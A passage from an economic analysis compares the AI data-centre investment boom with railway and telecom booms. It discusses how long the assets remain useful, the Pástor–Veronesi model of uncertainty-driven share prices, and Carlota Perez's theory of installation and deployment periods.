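Idle chips could be put back to use, however, if their price fell far enough. If the owner of the one-gigawatt campus failed after two years and somebody bought the computing equipment for a fifth of its original cost, the annual charge over the remaining four years would be about $1.7 billion, compared with $5.9 billion for the first owner. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, which reduces the advantage, but a buyer with a use for them could get a lot of cheap computing for a while. The buyer might use it to make something that lasts longer than the chips. Kshirsagar himself suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could be the useful leftovers of an AI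 bust.

The buildings and power supply would also remain. They account for a third of the cost, so on Goldman's estimate Americans are spending about 0.6% of GDP on them in 2026. This is slightly more than the average for electrification and half the telecom boom's peak, though the telecom figure also included electronics that soon became obsolete. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI equipment needs so much power and cooling that many older data centres can't house it without extensive alterations, and the buildings going up now could have the same problem with the next generation of chips. A connection to the power grid is more likely to remain useful, because almost any industry can use it.

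Kshirsagar has a separate worry that applies even without a bust. Railways charged by weight and distance. They could not see which farms were most profitable and did not go into farming themselves, so most of the gains from cheap transport went to their customers. AI suppliers can see which uses of their models are succeeding and offer competing products. If they do, investors might do better than railway shareholders did, and the public might benefit less than it did from the railways.

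His account of who controls the industry is out of date, though. It treats Anthropic as a dependent partner of Amazon, but Anthropic now also rents computing from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX and has raised over $100 billion from shareholders. Railways exploited their customers too. American railroads charged isolated towns as much as they could until regulators stopped them. Competition or regulation could likewise limit what AI suppliers charge, however long their chips last.

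Investment booms can leave useful assets behind, but the damage they cause should be counted too. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 railroads and brought a five-year depression. Aldasoro and colleagues compared several modern investment booms and found that GDP growth was, on average, more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. They found little sign of faster growth over the next five years. That is too short a period to judge a railway, whose benefits can grow for decades, but it covers most of the life of equipment that lasts six years.

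A bubble should also be judged against what people would have built without it. Britain would surely have had a railway network by 1860 anyway, perhaps a year or two later and with fewer duplicate lines. Odlyzko calls the expansion of the 1860s "large, but inefficient". Bubbles leave useful assets behind, but that doesn't mean they are a good way to get them.

### Pástor and Veronesi: prices that fall when a technology succeeds

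Building booms and share-price booms often come together. In 2009 the economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offered an explanation that does not require investors to be foolish. Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and that uncertainty raises the share prices of the companies using it because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses.

A standard formula for valuing a share shows how this works. If a dividend grows at a steady rate for ever, then:

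**share price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate)**

Suppose a share pays a dividend of $1 and investors require a return of 10%. If they are sure the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share will be worth either $12.50 or $50, and the average is $31.25. Average growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the price by more than half.

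While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors who own many different shares can ignore most of the risk. Once the whole economy starts to depend on it, a disappointment would hurt nearly everything they own, so they demand a higher return. If that return rises from 10% to 12%, the two possible values fall to $10 and $25, and their average falls to $17.50. The price has dropped by 44%, although nobody has learned anything bad about the technology. In hindsight this looks like a bubble that burst, but investors had no way to predict it.

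In the AI build-out, as in the earlier cases, high share prices make it cheaper for companies to raise money by selling shares, which encourages them to build just as the technology is starting to spread.

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American railroad shares from 1830 to 1861 and on technology shares from 1992 to 2005. They looked for signs that the risk was spreading to the whole economy, such as new-technology shares moving more closely with the rest of the market as adoption advanced. They reported that the evidence from both periods supported the model.

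The railroad evidence may have another explanation. In 1857 most of the railroads that Riddiough and Thompson studied were paying dividends they had not earned, so a fall in their share prices could mean that investors had stopped believing the accounts, rather than that they were demanding a higher return on a successful technology. Hindsight is also a problem, because the model covers technologies that turn out to be widely useful, and historians choose their examples from that group. Nor can the model explain Britain in the 1860s, when railways were a familiar technology and their shares were unpopular, yet companies built 5,000 miles of line.

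If the model is right about AI, AI shares could crash because AI had become important to the whole economy, so a crash would not show that AI had failed or that its investors had been irrational. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the model to support the view that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. The model implies that a company should sell shares while the uncertainty still makes them expensive. Alphabet and Anthropic have done that, whether or not for this reason. People who bought those shares could lose money even if AI does everything its supporters expect.

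### Perez: speculators build and later owners benefit

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies long waves of technological change, sees speculation as more useful. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides each revolution into two periods of roughly 20 to 30 years. During the first, installation, financiers looking for quick gains put so much money into the new industry that it builds far more infrastructure than it can yet use. The second, deployment, follows a crash and usually some new regulation. Companies run by people who know the business then use the cheap infrastructure to spread the technology through the rest of the economy.

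On this account, share prices and construction rise together because the same speculative money drives both. Overbuilding wastes investors' money, but it provides a whole network at once, before ordinary profit-seeking would have justified it. Perez's favourite cases fit this account well. The railway lines built in the 1840s carried Britain's traffic during the prosperous 1850s, and Global Crossing's cables became useful under an owner who had bought them cheaply.

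Odlyzko's research on British railways fits poorly with Perez's theory. Britain had three railway manias in about three decades, and he argues that standard long-cycle models do not account for them. Perez's theory has one installation period and one crash for each revolution, so the mania of the 1860s falls in the deployment period, when investment should have been sensible. Her periods are also easier to date afterwards than at the time. She starts the information revolution in 1971, with the microprocessor, and treats the dot-com crash as its turning point. AI could be a late part of that revolution or the start of another, and the two readings lead to opposite predictions about whether a crash is due.

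The money behind AI does not match her description of installation very closely either. Most of it has come from the profits of companies whose business is running data centres, and they have customers for much of what they are building. The borrowing by special-purpose vehicles and the most highly valued private start-ups look more like the speculative finance she describes.

People most often cite her account to argue that overbuilding can benefit later owners, and this is where it is least reassuring about AI. Those owners can benefit only if the assets last until demand catches up. Two-thirds of the money going into an AI campus buys assets that last about six years, so demand would have to catch up within that time.
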